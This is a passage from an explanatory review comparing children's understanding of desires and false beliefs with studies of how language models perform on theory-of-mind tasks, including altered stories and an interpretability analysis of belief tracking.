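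In *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of Desire Reports Is Robust to Conflict*, Harrigan, Hacquard and Lidz point out another weakness in the boat story. If Susi wanted the boat to go to the tree and it went to the house, it could still go to the tree afterwards, so her desire doesn't strictly conflict with what happened. They therefore used sentences about the present. In one story, a mother tells her daughter Megan to stay in the shopping cart, and Megan climbs out to get cereal. A puppet then says, "Mom wants Megan to be sitting in the cart right now", and the child being tested says whether the puppet is right. Some of the 44 three-year-olds heard only stories like this one, in which the child disobeys, and the others heard only stories in which the child obeys. The first group accepted 79% to 93% of the true sentences and 14% to 18% of the false ones.

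In a second experiment, 43 children played a card game against a puppet called Froggy. The colour of each card decided who could stamp their paper. When a colour let only Froggy stamp, the children agreed 74% of the time that Froggy wanted it, and 15% of the time that they wanted it themselves. So three-year-olds can describe a desire that conflicts with their own. But these children were mostly well over three and a half, and the researchers had excluded ten who could not learn the rules. They also didn't test the children on false beliefs, so the results don't show that children understand conflicting desires before they understand belief.

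### Wanting something bad

Wicked desires also can't be understood by thinking only about what is good. If Tom wants a monkey to tear up a frog's painting, nobody benefits, and the plan is attractive only from Tom's point of view. Earlier studies seemed to support the symmetry view. Yuill and colleagues (1996) found that children under about four expect someone whose wicked wish comes true to feel bad. But a child who knows what Tom wants may still be unsure how he will feel about a nasty deed. Children of around ten, who certainly understand desires, say that he would have mixed feelings.

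Schünemann and colleagues asked children about the desire directly. They tested 61 German children aged from two years seven months to four years ten months. A puppet called Tom said what a monkey should do with something a frog had made. Tom's wish was either wicked (to tear the painting) or neutral (to hang the necklace on its stand). The monkey always did something else, and the child had to say what Tom had wanted. The researchers divided the children into two groups at about three years and five months. The table shows how many answered every available question of each kind correctly.

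| | Wicked desires | Neutral desires | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger half | 21 of 31 | 14 of 30 | 6 of 31 |
| Older half | 21 of 29 | 18 of 29 | 22 of 29 |

Sixteen of the younger children passed the test of wicked desires but failed the test of false beliefs, and only one did the reverse. After the researchers controlled for age, children who did well on wicked desires were no more likely to do well on false beliefs. On the symmetry view, children who do well on one should tend to do well on the other, and wicked desires should be harder than neutral ones, but the younger children found the wicked ones easier.

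That last result also raises a doubt about the test. Tearing up a painting is more memorable than hanging up a necklace, so some children may have remembered Tom's words without thinking much about what he wanted. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because in a pilot study children's scores on a version about beliefs instead of desires correlated closely with their scores on the standard false-belief task. But some of the gap between 21 children and 6 may come from the difference in questions, since one was about what someone said and the other about what someone will do.

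### A race against a puppet

By 2013 the defenders of the symmetry view had proposed competition as a stricter test than the boat story. They argued that a child can deal with Susi and Tom one at a time, working out what is good for her and then what is good for him, without considering the two desires together. In competition, a player has to consider her rival's desire in order to know what she wants herself.

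Proft, Hoss and colleagues (2021), in *Do children understand desires before they understand beliefs?*, express this difference as payoffs, writing (1;0) when player A gets one unit and player B gets none. In the boat story, the choice is between (1;0) and (0;1), so either A gets her wish or B does. A can tell which she prefers from her own payoff. In the competitive case, the choice is between (1;0) and (1;1). A gets the same either way, so she has a reason to choose (1;0) only if she is trying to beat B and understands that B wants the other unit. The bead game works the same way, because a player gains one bead whether she takes it from the pot or from a rival.

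Proft and colleagues tested both kinds of payoff in one game, which 81 three-year-olds played against a puppet called Sticky. The first player to cross a painted river won a sticker, and each player needed two blocks as stepping stones. A spinning arrow pointed to one of two trays, and the players received the blocks on that tray. One tray held a block for the child alone. The other held a block for Sticky alone in the games of 42 children, and a block for each player in the games of the other 39.

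Every child played four races. In two, the experimenter asked which side the child wanted the arrow to point to and which side Sticky wanted. After the spin, she asked whether each of them was happy or sad. In the other two races, the child simply chose a tray. The children also did two false-belief tasks, on which they scored below chance. The table gives average scores out of two for the 60 children who failed at least one of those tasks. An asterisk marks a score reliably better than guessing.

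| What the child had to do | (1;0) or (0;1) | (1;0) or (1;1) | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say which side each player wants | 1.12* | 0.81* | 0.5 |
| Say how each player feels | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| Choose the tray that helps only the child | 1.36* | 0.81 | 1.0 |

Even children who did not reliably understand false beliefs could say what both players wanted, at least when only one of them could get a block. In the competitive game, they also answered this question correctly more often than chance, but they did not choose the competitive tray. Proft and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds understand competing desires but don't always act on this.

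A child could understand the competition and still have good reason to choose the tray with two blocks. Sticky had said that he wanted the sticker, and even two-year-olds tend to share when someone asks and they lose nothing by it. The race also had two rounds, so a child who let Sticky have a block in the first could still win in the second. This may also explain the poor scores on feelings. When the arrow gave both players a block, the child's answer counted as correct only if she said she was sad, although she had just moved closer to the prize.

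But the 0.81 for saying what the players want is weaker evidence than it looks. An answer counted only if the child was right about both players, and a child who guessed about both would score the 0.5 in the last column. A child who thinks about one player at a time, as the symmetry view supposes, would know that Sticky wants the tray with a block for Sticky, so she would always get that part right. Both trays have a block for the child herself, so she would have no preference and would guess. She would then be right about both players half the time and score 1.0, which is higher than the children's 0.81. Their score therefore doesn't show that they saw any point in keeping a block from Sticky.

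The study also provides stronger evidence against the symmetry view. If understanding desires and understanding beliefs depended on the same ability, children who did well on one should tend to do well on the other. But scores on the questions about desires did not correlate with scores on false beliefs (r = −0.05). Choosing the tray that helped only the child did not correlate with false-belief scores either (r = 0.04), although results from the bead game had suggested that it would.

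Politeness might explain why children in the bead game did not poach first, but it explains less convincingly why they didn't retaliate. But some three-year-olds are clearly competitive. In the card game with Froggy, one colour let both players stamp, and 30 of the children tended to say that neither player wanted it. Since nobody knows whether those children understood false beliefs, children may come to understand competition and belief at about the same time.

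### Infants who seem to follow false beliefs

Evidence for an early understanding of belief comes from young children's behavior rather than their answers. Clements and Perner (1994) watched where children looked during a false-belief story. Of those aged from almost three to four and a half, 90% looked first at the empty place where the character had left the object, but only 45% said that he would search there.

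Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) then tested 15-month-old infants. An adult saw an object in one place, and someone moved it while she was away. When she came back, the infants looked longer if she searched where the object really was than if she searched where she had last seen it. Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that the infants expected her to act on her false belief.

Steglich-Petersen and Michael (2015) review similar results from other methods. Two-year-olds looked in advance at the place where a misinformed person would search (Southgate and colleagues, 2007). Infants aged 18 months took account of an adult's false belief when working out what he was trying to do and helping him (Buttelmann and colleagues, 2009). Infants of the same age also changed their expectations if someone told an adult that a ball had moved, but not if the person only said they liked the ball (Song and colleagues,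 2008). This result is hard to explain if infants track only what a person has seen.

There are several explanations that don't require infants to understand belief:

- Perner and Ruffman (2005) suggest that infants learn rules about behaviour, such as that people look for things where they last saw them. Each new kind of experiment may require another rule, although a few general rules might cover most of them.
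- Heyes (2014) suggests that infants look longer at whatever combination of colours, shapes and movements is newest to them, and that in many of these experiments this happens to be the scene that conflicts with the false belief.
- Apperly and Butterfill (2009) suggest that infants keep track of where a person last encountered an object. This is a relation between the person, the object and a place, and it lets infants predict a search without understanding that someone can represent the world wrongly.

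A study that followed the same children for several years gives some support to these leaner readings. Thoermer and colleagues (2012) found that 18-month-olds who passed a looking test about an object's location were more likely at four to correctly answer a spoken false-belief question about a location, but no more likely to correctly answer one about a container's contents. If the infants had a general concept of belief, it should have helped with both. Steglich-Petersen and Michael call this only weak evidence, because the two spoken tasks may differ in other ways.

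By 2015, several groups had reportedly replicated the looking-time result. Later attempts to repeat the infant studies have had mixed results, and the test of where two-year-olds look in advance has replicated especially poorly. Kampis and colleagues (2021), a team that included two of the original researchers, repeated that test in two laboratories. The toddlers did not reliably look ahead to the right place even when the person had no false belief. This result tells us little about whether toddlers understand beliefs, but it means that the original experiment no longer counts as good evidence that they do.

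Even if the infant results are sound, they don't show that belief comes as early as desire. A fair comparison would use looking times for both. On that measure, infants seem to follow people's goals by five months, and in one study by three. Most looking experiments on false belief tested infants of 13 months or more, although Kovács and colleagues (2010) reported an effect at seven months. Regardless of the infant results, children can answer questions about desires before they can answer questions about beliefs.

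### Where desires are ahead and where they are not

The gap is clearest when researchers compare what children say someone wants with what the same children predict from a false belief. Many children can report incompatible or wicked desires soon after they turn three, while most pass the false-belief task at about four. In Schünemann and colleagues' study, the gap had disappeared in the older half of the group. These ages suggest a lag of about a year at most, and probably nearer six months when neither task requires the child to set aside a known fact, as in the parents' reports on differing tastes and differing opinions.

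The lag is much less certain when children use their understanding of desires. Three-year-olds are not reliably better at saying how two rivals will feel than at predicting what someone with a false belief will do. They also may not see the point of thwarting a rival until they understand false beliefs.

Some desires are still hard for children to predict at an age when most pass the false-belief task. Martin-Ordas and Atance (2021), in *What will you want tomorrow?*, tested 144 children aged three to five and 48 adults. In the most relevant condition, the experimenter said that she liked crisps more than water but had just eaten a bag of them and was very thirsty. Participants had to say which she would want the next day. Adults chose crisps 92% of the time, but only 36% of three-year-olds and 38% of both four- and five-year-olds did so. When she had not mentioned being thirsty, most children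 chose crisps for the next day. The children were not simply projecting their own thirst onto her, because only she was supposed to have eaten crisps, and whether they said they were thirsty made no difference to what they chose for her. Nobody had told them that she would have a drink before the next day, and they may not have considered it.

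## Why would desires come first, and would the reasons apply to a model trained on text?

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why children understand desires before beliefs, and more than one may be right. Some depend on facts about childhood. A child has wants of her own, sees the same room as the people she is watching, and spends much of the day negotiating over toys and food. A language model trained on text has no such childhood, so whether it should also find desires easier than beliefs depends on which explanations are correct.

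### Holding back one's own view

Alan Leslie, Tim German and others attribute children's later understanding of beliefs to executive function, the abilities people use to control their attention and hold back habitual responses. A child watching the Sally-Anne test knows the marble is in the box and must hold this knowledge back to say that Sally will look in the basket. When Susi and Tom disagree about where their boat should go, the child has no view of her own to hold back.

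Children who do well on tests of executive function also tend to do well on false-belief tasks. In one test of executive function, the child has to obey a nice puppet and ignore a nasty one. *Executive function plays a role in coordinating different perspectives* (Fizke, Barthel and colleagues, 2014) also describes a patient with brain damage and severe executive problems, whom Samson and colleagues studied in 2005. He failed false-belief tasks when he knew where the object was, but passed a version in which he didn't know.

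The main problem with this executive explanation is that children can hold back their own desires while they still have trouble with beliefs. Most of Wellman and Woolley's three-year-olds correctly predicted that Betsy would choose the activity they themselves had rejected. In Rakoczy and colleagues' sticker game, children did as well when they were playing as when they were watching. If the obstacle were holding back one's own view, playing should have been harder than watching, and as hard as a false-belief task.

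In *Executive function and the development of belief–desire psychology*, Rakoczy (2010) found that children with better executive function were better at attributing incompatible desires as well as false beliefs. The link remained after he controlled for age, vocabulary and working memory. Fizke and colleagues found that such links were strongest when the child's own belief or desire conflicted with the other person's.

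So executive function seems to help children deal with conflicting desires as well as conflicting beliefs. Beliefs may still demand more of it, but that difference would need an explanation. Westra adds in *Talking about Minds* that executive demands cannot account for the evidence that social and linguistic factors also affect when children pass the false-belief task.

### Thinking about representations

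Josef Perner attributes children's progress at about age four to a new ability to think about representations as representations, which psychologists call metarepresentation. A child with this ability understands that Sally represents the world in a certain way and that she can get it wrong.

But a desire also represents something that may not be the case, so understanding it should require the same ability. Perner therefore holds that full concepts of belief and desire develop together. In their study of wicked desires, Schünemann and colleagues found no link between children's understanding of desires and of beliefs, which counts against Perner's view.

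Another response is to accept that beliefs require metarepresentation but deny that desires do. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) show how this could work by treating a theory of mind as a small, specialised programming language. Their example, memo, has statements such as "knows", "thinks" and "wants", which researchers combine into programs that model particular social situations. To represent a three-year-old's theory of mind, Chandra and colleagues propose memo-junior, a version without "thinks".

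Suppose a child finds a pencil in a candy box and has to say what a friend outside the room will expect to find there. In memo, the "thinks" statement contains a second description of the box, in which it holds candy, so the program predicts that the friend will guess candy. In memo-junior, a programmer cannot write this second description, and the closest option is to write that the friend "knows" what is in the box. The program then predicts that the friend will guess a pencil, which is what three-year-olds predict.

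A "wants" statement does not need a second description of the world, because the program works out the possible outcomes by looking ahead. Memo-junior can therefore model the broccoli experiment. By analogy, a child could understand desires before she acquires the more complex structure that beliefs require.

This shows that a theory of desire can work without a concept of belief. It is weaker evidence that children develop this way, because Chandra and colleagues left out "thinks" on the assumption that three-year-olds cannot represent false beliefs. They also measured complexity, for example by the amount of code and the running time, but they compared "thinks" with "knows", not with "wants".

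deAlwis (2025), in *Factive Mentalizing and the Attribution of Desire*, disputes the idea that desires are simpler to represent. If one friend wants the Celtics to win and another wants them to lose, an observer has to keep the two outcomes apart from each other and from the facts, just as with beliefs. deAlwis suggests that desires are easier because they are obvious from what people do, whereas beliefs take more working out.

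### What children hear and argue about

Rakoczy and colleagues suggest that children get more practice with desires than with beliefs. People usually mention beliefs only when there is some doubt. They say, for example, that a woman bought a lawnmower because it mows well, not because she thinks it does. When young children cooperate, they have to agree about what to do, and most of their quarrels are also about what to do, rarely about what is true.

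Steglich-Petersen and Michael object that this experiential explanation assumes people talk about desires and leave out beliefs, without explaining why. They would also expect the order to vary more from child to child if it were correct, because some children hear much more talk about beliefs than others.

Deaf children with hearing parents often miss much of this talk, yet they go through the steps in the usual order, only later. What children hear may explain why the order of some later steps differs between countries, but there is little evidence that it explains why desires come first.

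### Truth and fulfilment

Rakoczy and colleagues also suggest a normative explanation, in which people judge beliefs and desires by different standards. A belief ought to be true when someone holds it, and others can ask for evidence, whereas a desire is usually about the future, and people don't have to justify liking a food such as broccoli. Having to consider whether a belief is true may make beliefs harder to attribute.

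Rakoczy's 2010 paper connects this idea to executive function. People normally assume that beliefs are true, so they must suppress that assumption to attribute a false one. They don't normally assume that desires have been fulfilled, so attributing an unfulfilled desire requires no similar suppression. Sabbagh and colleagues (2006) found some support for this. Children's executive function correlated with their understanding of false beliefs and misleading signposts, but not of outdated photographs, which aren't false because they still accurately show the scene at the time they were taken.

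Steglich-Petersen and Michael reply that the same difference could make desires harder. If beliefs are normally true, an observer can usually attribute one without imagining the world as other than it is. Attributing an unfulfilled desire requires imagining something that does not yet exist. This is a good reply for true beliefs, but it does not help with false ones, because the observer can't attribute those by assuming that beliefs are true.

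Rakoczy's own results are a bigger problem, because they link executive function to attributing incompatible desires. If executive function mattered only for suppressing the assumption that beliefs are true, we would expect no such link.

### The cookie jar

Steglich-Petersen and Michael base their own explanation on what each concept allows a child to do. In their example, Bob watches Sally open a jar because she wants cookies and believes there are some inside. A full explanation would attribute both the desire and the belief to Sally. They ask whether Bob could explain her action with only one of these concepts and supply the rest from his own mind.

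If Bob has only the concept of desire, he can predict what Sally will do by combining her desire for cookies with his own belief about the jar. He doesn't need a concept of belief to do this, because he treats what he believes as a fact about the jar. The prediction works only if Sally believes the same thing about the jar. Steglich-Petersen and Michael argue that such agreement is common, because young children mostly watch people deal with nearby objects that everyone can inspect.

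If Bob has only the concept of belief, he can attribute to Sally the belief that there are cookies in the jar. But he needs something to take the place of her desire, and none of the candidates works well:

- **His desire to have cookies himself.** This would explain why Bob might open the jar, but not why Sally does.
- **His desire that Sally get cookies.** This is at least a desire for the outcome that Sally wants. But people, and especially infants, don't want things on other people's behalf often enough for Bob to rely on this.
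- **His view that cookies are good.** This works if Sally shares his taste. But adults spend much of their time pursuing things that a small child sees no point in.

Bob's own desires are also harder to use in an explanation than his beliefs. Accepting an explanation means believing it, so his belief about the jar can be part of his explanation directly. His wish for Sally to get cookies cannot, because a wish is not a claim about why she acted. He would first have to form a belief about his wish, which requires the concept of desire.

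A concept of belief is therefore of little use without a concept of desire, which is useful on its own. This functional account also explains that adults can leave beliefs out of their explanations because their listeners usually share those beliefs, which the experiential account leaves unexplained. The functional account is also compatible with Perner's idea that both concepts depend on a single ability. Children would become good at reasoning about desires first because they would succeed at it more often.

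The argument depends on people sharing beliefs more often than desires, and this is not always so. When everyone knows the goal, a belief can be enough to explain an action. If someone asks why a footballer took a penalty to the right, we can answer that she saw the goalkeeper go left. In hide-and-seek, too, each player knows what the others want and has to work out what they know. Steglich-Petersen and Michael are probably right that small children more often watch people who share their beliefs but not their desires than the reverse, but they have no count of how often each happens.

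The argument also explains why children don't understand beliefs before desires, but it explains less well why they understand beliefs later. Once a child understands desires, a concept of belief becomes useful whenever someone looks in the wrong place. Steglich-Petersen and Michael could answer that this happens too rarely to give a child much practice. But the argument gives no reason to expect a delay of six months or a year rather than a few weeks.

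Steglich-Petersen and Michael make two testable predictions. Infants should pass a desire version of any looking-time task at an earlier age than the belief version. Adults who are hurried or distracted should make more mistakes about beliefs than about desires. deAlwis cites evidence that adults infer desires quickly and spontaneously, which fits the second prediction, but a proper test would have to compare desires with beliefs in the same task.

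### Beliefs and desires in the brain

Brain development might also help explain why children understand desires before beliefs. In *Children's belief- and desire-reasoning in the temporoparietal junction*, researchers shone near-infrared light through the scalp to measure blood oxygen near the surface of the brain while children aged six to ten answered questions. They focused mainly on the right temporoparietal junction, an area behind and above the right ear that is especially active when adults reason about beliefs.

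This area responded more strongly when the children answered questions about beliefs than about desires (p = 0.043). In the main analysis, its responses to questions about desires and questions about physical facts did not differ reliably. The researchers suggest that, as this area becomes specialised for beliefs, children build an understanding of beliefs on their earlier understanding of desires.

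The evidence is limited because only 11 of the 21 children remained in the final analysis. The children also got far more belief questions wrong than desire questions, so the extra activity may reflect effort. The researchers think this is unlikely, because adults who answered nearly everything correctly also showed different electrical activity for beliefs and desires over the right rear of the head.

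However, only the belief questions required the children to compare a thought with the facts. For beliefs, they had to decide which character would say "I was right" or "I was wrong" on seeing what was in a box. For desires, they had to decide who would say "I'll have some" or "I won't have any". The children were also well past the age at which most pass the false-belief task, so their brain activity may be a result of learning to reason about beliefs, and not the reason that this learning takes longer.

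### A model that learns from text

None of these works predicts the order in which a text-trained model would learn to reason about desires and beliefs, so the predictions in the table are inferences. A model doesn't have an age as a child does, but researchers can compare versions of it from different stages of training, or compare larger and smaller models. They can also give a single model matched questions about desires and beliefs and see which kind it gets wrong more often.

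| Explanation | Inferred prediction for a text-trained model |
|---|---|
| Executive | Desires are easier than false beliefs, but the gap shrinks when the story does not reveal the facts |
| Metarepresentational (Perner) | Understanding of false beliefs and of incompatible desires improves together |
| Domain-specific language (Chandra and colleagues) | Desires come first, unless the model picks up the structure of beliefs from language early on |
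| Experiential | The order depends on how often the training text discusses desires and beliefs |
| Normative | False beliefs and misleading signs are harder than desires and outdated photographs |
| Functional | Desires have a smaller advantage than in children, and unusual desires cause mistakes |

The executive prediction assumes that a model has no strong preferences of its own, so it has nothing to suppress when a character prefers broccoli to crackers. But when a story says the marble is in the box, that fact competes with Sally's false belief. A diverse-beliefs story never reveals the truth, so it contains no competing fact, and the model should do about as well on it as on a story about different tastes.

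The experiential prediction is hard to guess without counting how often text mentions beliefs and desires. Writers often leave out beliefs for the same reason that speakers do, which would favour desires. But novels, news reports and arguments discuss at length what people think, and psychologists have retold the Sally-Anne story many times. A model may therefore have had more practice with false-belief tasks than with discrepant-desire tasks, the reverse of a toddler's experience.

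Text may also remove some of the obstacles that children face. Chandra and colleagues suggest that children may get new concepts, such as the one behind "thinks", partly from language. A model's training text is full of sentences about what people think, many of which put one description of the world inside another. If desires are easier for children because they are visible in people's actions, as deAlwis proposes, this advantage should disappear when a story states what a character wants and believes, but remain when it describes only what the character does.

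The cookie-jar argument changes the most when applied to a model trained on text. Bob can rely on his own belief about the jar because Sally shares it, as people usually share beliefs about the things around them. But a model learns only from text, and the plots of stories often depend on mistakes, secrets and lies. The assumption that everyone knows the facts would probably be wrong more often in fiction than in everyday life, so a model would benefit more than a toddler from learning about beliefs early.

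A model also has no evident wants to use in place of Sally's, but its training text contains a lot about what people usually like. It could assume that Sally wants what most people want, and it would be right more often than a toddler who assumes that everyone shares his tastes. This would make the belief-only shortcut more useful to a model than to a child. The model would still be wrong about a character who prefers broccoli to crackers, unless it used the information about her in the story.

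A model that did better on desires than on false beliefs would fit several of these explanations. Researchers could help tell them apart by changing one detail of a story at a time. If the advantage disappeared whenever the story didn't say what was true, the likely cause would be competition between the facts and the character's belief. If the model failed mainly on unusual tastes, it would probably be filling in what people typically want instead of working out what this character wants.

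## How well do language models reason about beliefs?

Leading language models have answered standard false-belief questions about as well as adults since GPT-4 came out in 2023. They do worse when the story is unfamiliar, when a small change makes the character's belief true, or when many people come and go. Newer models make fewer of these mistakes but still make some. Researchers disagree about whether the successes amount to theory of mind, partly because they use the term differently.

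### Early successes

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) tested eleven models on 40 false-belief tasks. Half followed the Sally-Anne pattern, in which someone moves an object while its owner is away. The other half used a container with a misleading label. In one of these, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, and she reads the label without looking inside. The model had to complete one sentence about what Sam sees when she opens the bag (popcorn) and another about what she tells a friend she has found (chocolate).

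A model could get the second sentence right by always repeating the label, or by assuming that characters in such stories are always mistaken. Kosinski therefore added three control versions in which Sam's belief is true because she looks inside first, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. He also repeated all four versions with popcorn and chocolate swapped. Each task thus had eight scenarios with two sentences each, and a model had to complete all 16 correctly to solve it. A model that guessed between the two words would solve a task about once in 65,000 attempts.

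The oldest models solved no tasks. A version of GPT-3 from November 2022 and ChatGPT-3.5 from March 2023 each solved 20%, and GPT-4 from June 2023 solved 75%. Kosinski compares GPT-4's score to that of six-year-olds, but those children took different tests in earlier studies, so the comparison is rough.

The control versions made a large difference. Kosinski's first draft, from February 2023, omitted them. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) reports that this draft put GPT-3.5, the best model of the time, on a level with nine-year-olds.

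*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B with 250 people on five kinds of test. The models and the people all scored close to perfect on false beliefs, even with newly written stories. GPT-4 scored higher than people on hints, irony and stories about lies and misunderstandings, but lower on faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it.

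In one faux pas story, Lisa calls Jill's curtains horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 replied that the story didn't make this clear. When the researchers asked instead which was more likely, GPT-4 answered correctly every time. GPT-4 could evidently make the inference, but its original answers had been too cautious. LLaMA2-70B, by contrast, beat people on the original faux pas test, but follow-up tests suggested that it tended to say that characters didn't know things whether or not the story supported this.

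### Beliefs about beliefs

Several researchers also tested second-order attribution, which is working out what one person thinks another person thinks. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) compared eleven models with 73 children aged seven to ten. In one story, Sally and Anne are in a park with an ice-cream van by the fountain. Anne goes home for her wallet. The ice-cream man tells Sally that he is moving to the swings, then meets Anne on the way and tells her too. Sally doesn't know that he told Anne, so she thinks Anne has gone to the fountain to buy ice cream.

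Most of the larger models beat the seven- and eight-year-olds on first-order stories, but among models trained to follow instructions, only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also beat them on second-order ones. The scoring may have favoured the models, because two of the three points for each story were for explaining the answer, and the children had to type their explanations.

Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, went further by using statements that nest up to five characters' mental states. They call these "sixth-order" because they also count the reader's state of mind. They wrote seven short stories and asked whether statements about the stories were true or false. More than 29,000 people each judged one statement. The table uses this reference's way of counting.

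| Order of attribution | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Second | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| Third | 73% | 79% | 82% |
| Fourth | 82% | 77% | 98% |
| Fifth | 93% | 71% | 82% |
| All | 89% | 84% | 90% |

Street and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 outperforms adults on the most deeply nested statements, where it scored 93% and people scored 82%. But their direct comparison found no significant difference at that level, and people were significantly better one level below it. Each percentage is based on only 14 statements, which the researchers presented in four slightly different ways. The percentages for people also measure how often the majority was right, which can differ a good deal from how often a typical person is right. The statements involve feelings and other mental states as well as beliefs, so the results are not about belief alone.

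### Small changes to the stories

Ullman changed the story about Sam's popcorn so that the bag was made of transparent plastic. Sam can now see the popcorn, so the label should no longer mislead her. When GPT-3.5 had to complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", it gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%.

In a second sentence, Sam was delighted to have found the bag, and GPT-3.5 had to fill in what she loved eating. It favoured popcorn, by 58% to 36%. If Sam is delighted because she thinks the bag contains a food she loves, the two answers contradict each other. Ullman had first reported that GPT-3.5 got both sentences wrong, and he traced the discrepancy to an extra space in his original story. A model that reliably tracks what Sam believes should not change its answer because of a typing error.

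GPT-3.5 also went on answering "chocolate" after other changes that should have stopped the label from misleading Sam:

- Sam cannot read (98%).
- A friend has told her that the bag contains popcorn, and she believes her friend (97%).
- Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself (87%).

In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. When Ullman asked where Mark thought the cat was, GPT-3.5 chose the basket with 99% probability, although Mark had moved the cat himself. Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than the average score. For example, someone who can answer 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 but not 213 × 261 may have memorised a table without learning to multiply.

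In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), Shapira, Levy and colleagues turned these changes into a larger test and gave it to GPT-4. On the original stories about moved objects, GPT-4 scored 97.5%. When the containers were transparent, or the object was *on* them instead of *in* them, it scored 0%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so GPT-4 must have consistently given the answer that would be correct if the character were mistaken. An older GPT-3 model had scored 67% and 71% on the same two changes.

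Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shallow shortcuts, and they suggest two reasons. People seldom write about someone who looks for a thing where it is and finds it, so models may have learned to predict a surprise. Developers also train newer models to be helpful, which may lead the models to treat every detail as relevant, including a label that nobody needs to read.

People find some of these stories hard too. Strachan and colleagues gave the altered versions to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. The wording may be part of the reason. Ullman's story about the cat in a transparent box still ends with the statement that John "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away", which a reader could reasonably take as a hint that John is wrong about where the cat is.

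### Do the failures concern beliefs?

Models might reason correctly about beliefs and still fail on the transparent container because they don't infer that people can see through it. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this by spelling out one step of the reasoning at a time. The table shows how often two models from 2023 then answered correctly. The researchers ran the last two versions later, on GPT-4 only.

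| What the story says | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | – | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | – | 27% |

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, take this experiment as evidence that many of the errors come from a poor model of the world rather than a failure to represent beliefs. But the results only partly support this. Saying that anyone could see into the container did not help. GPT-4 did well only when the story said that the character recognised the contents, which comes close to stating what she believes.

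Pi and colleagues say the step from looking at something to recognising it is arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. They also argue that GPT-4 was doing more than matching familiar patterns, because the versions it solved were no more like the original stories than the versions it failed. GPT-4 could apparently use a fact about what a character knew but often failed to work that fact out from what the character could see.

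Newer "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they cope much better with altered stories. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), such models failed completely on only two kinds of change. These were 2A and 2B, Ullman's labels for making the container transparent and changing "in" to "on" in stories about moved objects. In one failure, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and answered as if it were one. The 2026 paper argues that this was not simply a memorised response, because the change is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene.

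### How a model keeps track of beliefs

A model's answers alone don't show how it reached them. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) examined the internal computations of two Llama 3 models and one Qwen2.5 model as they processed very short stories. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. When asked what Bob believes each container holds, the model should answer "beer" for the bottle and "unknown" for the cup.

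A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates the list in a series of layers. A process called attention lets it copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Prakash and colleagues found that the models used attention to look back through the story in stages:

1. The model marks each character, container and drink by its order of appearance. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first container and beer is the first drink.
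2. At the word "beer", the model stores copies of the marks for Bob and the bottle next to the mark for "first drink".
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model copies their marks to the end of the text. It looks back for the place where the same two marks occur together and retrieves "first drink".
4. It looks back again, this time for the first drink, and retrieves the word "beer".

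This arrangement is useful because the model reads the story before the question, and the question determines which fact it needs. The model therefore stores the facts in a form it can look up later.

To test this account, the researchers copied numbers from the model's processing of one story into its processing of another. Suppose the right answer to the original story is "coffee", the second drink it mentions. The other story has different drinks and reverses the order of the characters and containers. Its right answer is "tea", the first drink it mentions. The researchers copied the numbers at the last token of the tea story to the same position in the coffee story.

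When they did this after layer 56 of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the answer changed to "tea", so the model had already retrieved the word by then. Between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The account predicts this, because at that stage the model had retrieved only the mark for "first drink", and the first drink in the original story was beer. The effect was consistent across 80 pairs of stories.

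If a story says that Bob can see what Carla does, the model adds another mark that links the two characters. It uses this mark to look up what Carla did and add it to what Bob knows.

These experiments are good evidence that the models have a general method for such stories and are not just repeating memorised text. But the four steps above would also answer the question "What did Bob put in the bottle?", which isn't about beliefs. The extra step for what Bob can see is more specific to theory of mind. In these stories, a character either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it, so nobody has a false belief. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM, another set of stories about beliefs. They studied only stories for which the models gave correct answers, so their account doesn't explain why models fail on others.

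### When false-belief answers appear in training

Researchers can also test saved copies of a model from different points in its training. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) did this with two families of open models, Olmo2 and Pythia, in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*. They used 192 short passages in which someone moves an object and another character either sees this or does not. The model has to complete the last sentence with the place where that character "thinks" the object is or where she "looks for" it.

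Success required both a large model and a lot of training text. The Pythia models, which were trained on roughly a tenth as much text as the Olmo2 models, stayed at chance whatever their size. The smallest Olmo2 model did not improve much either. Only the two larger Olmo2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, rose above chance overall, late in the first stage of training.

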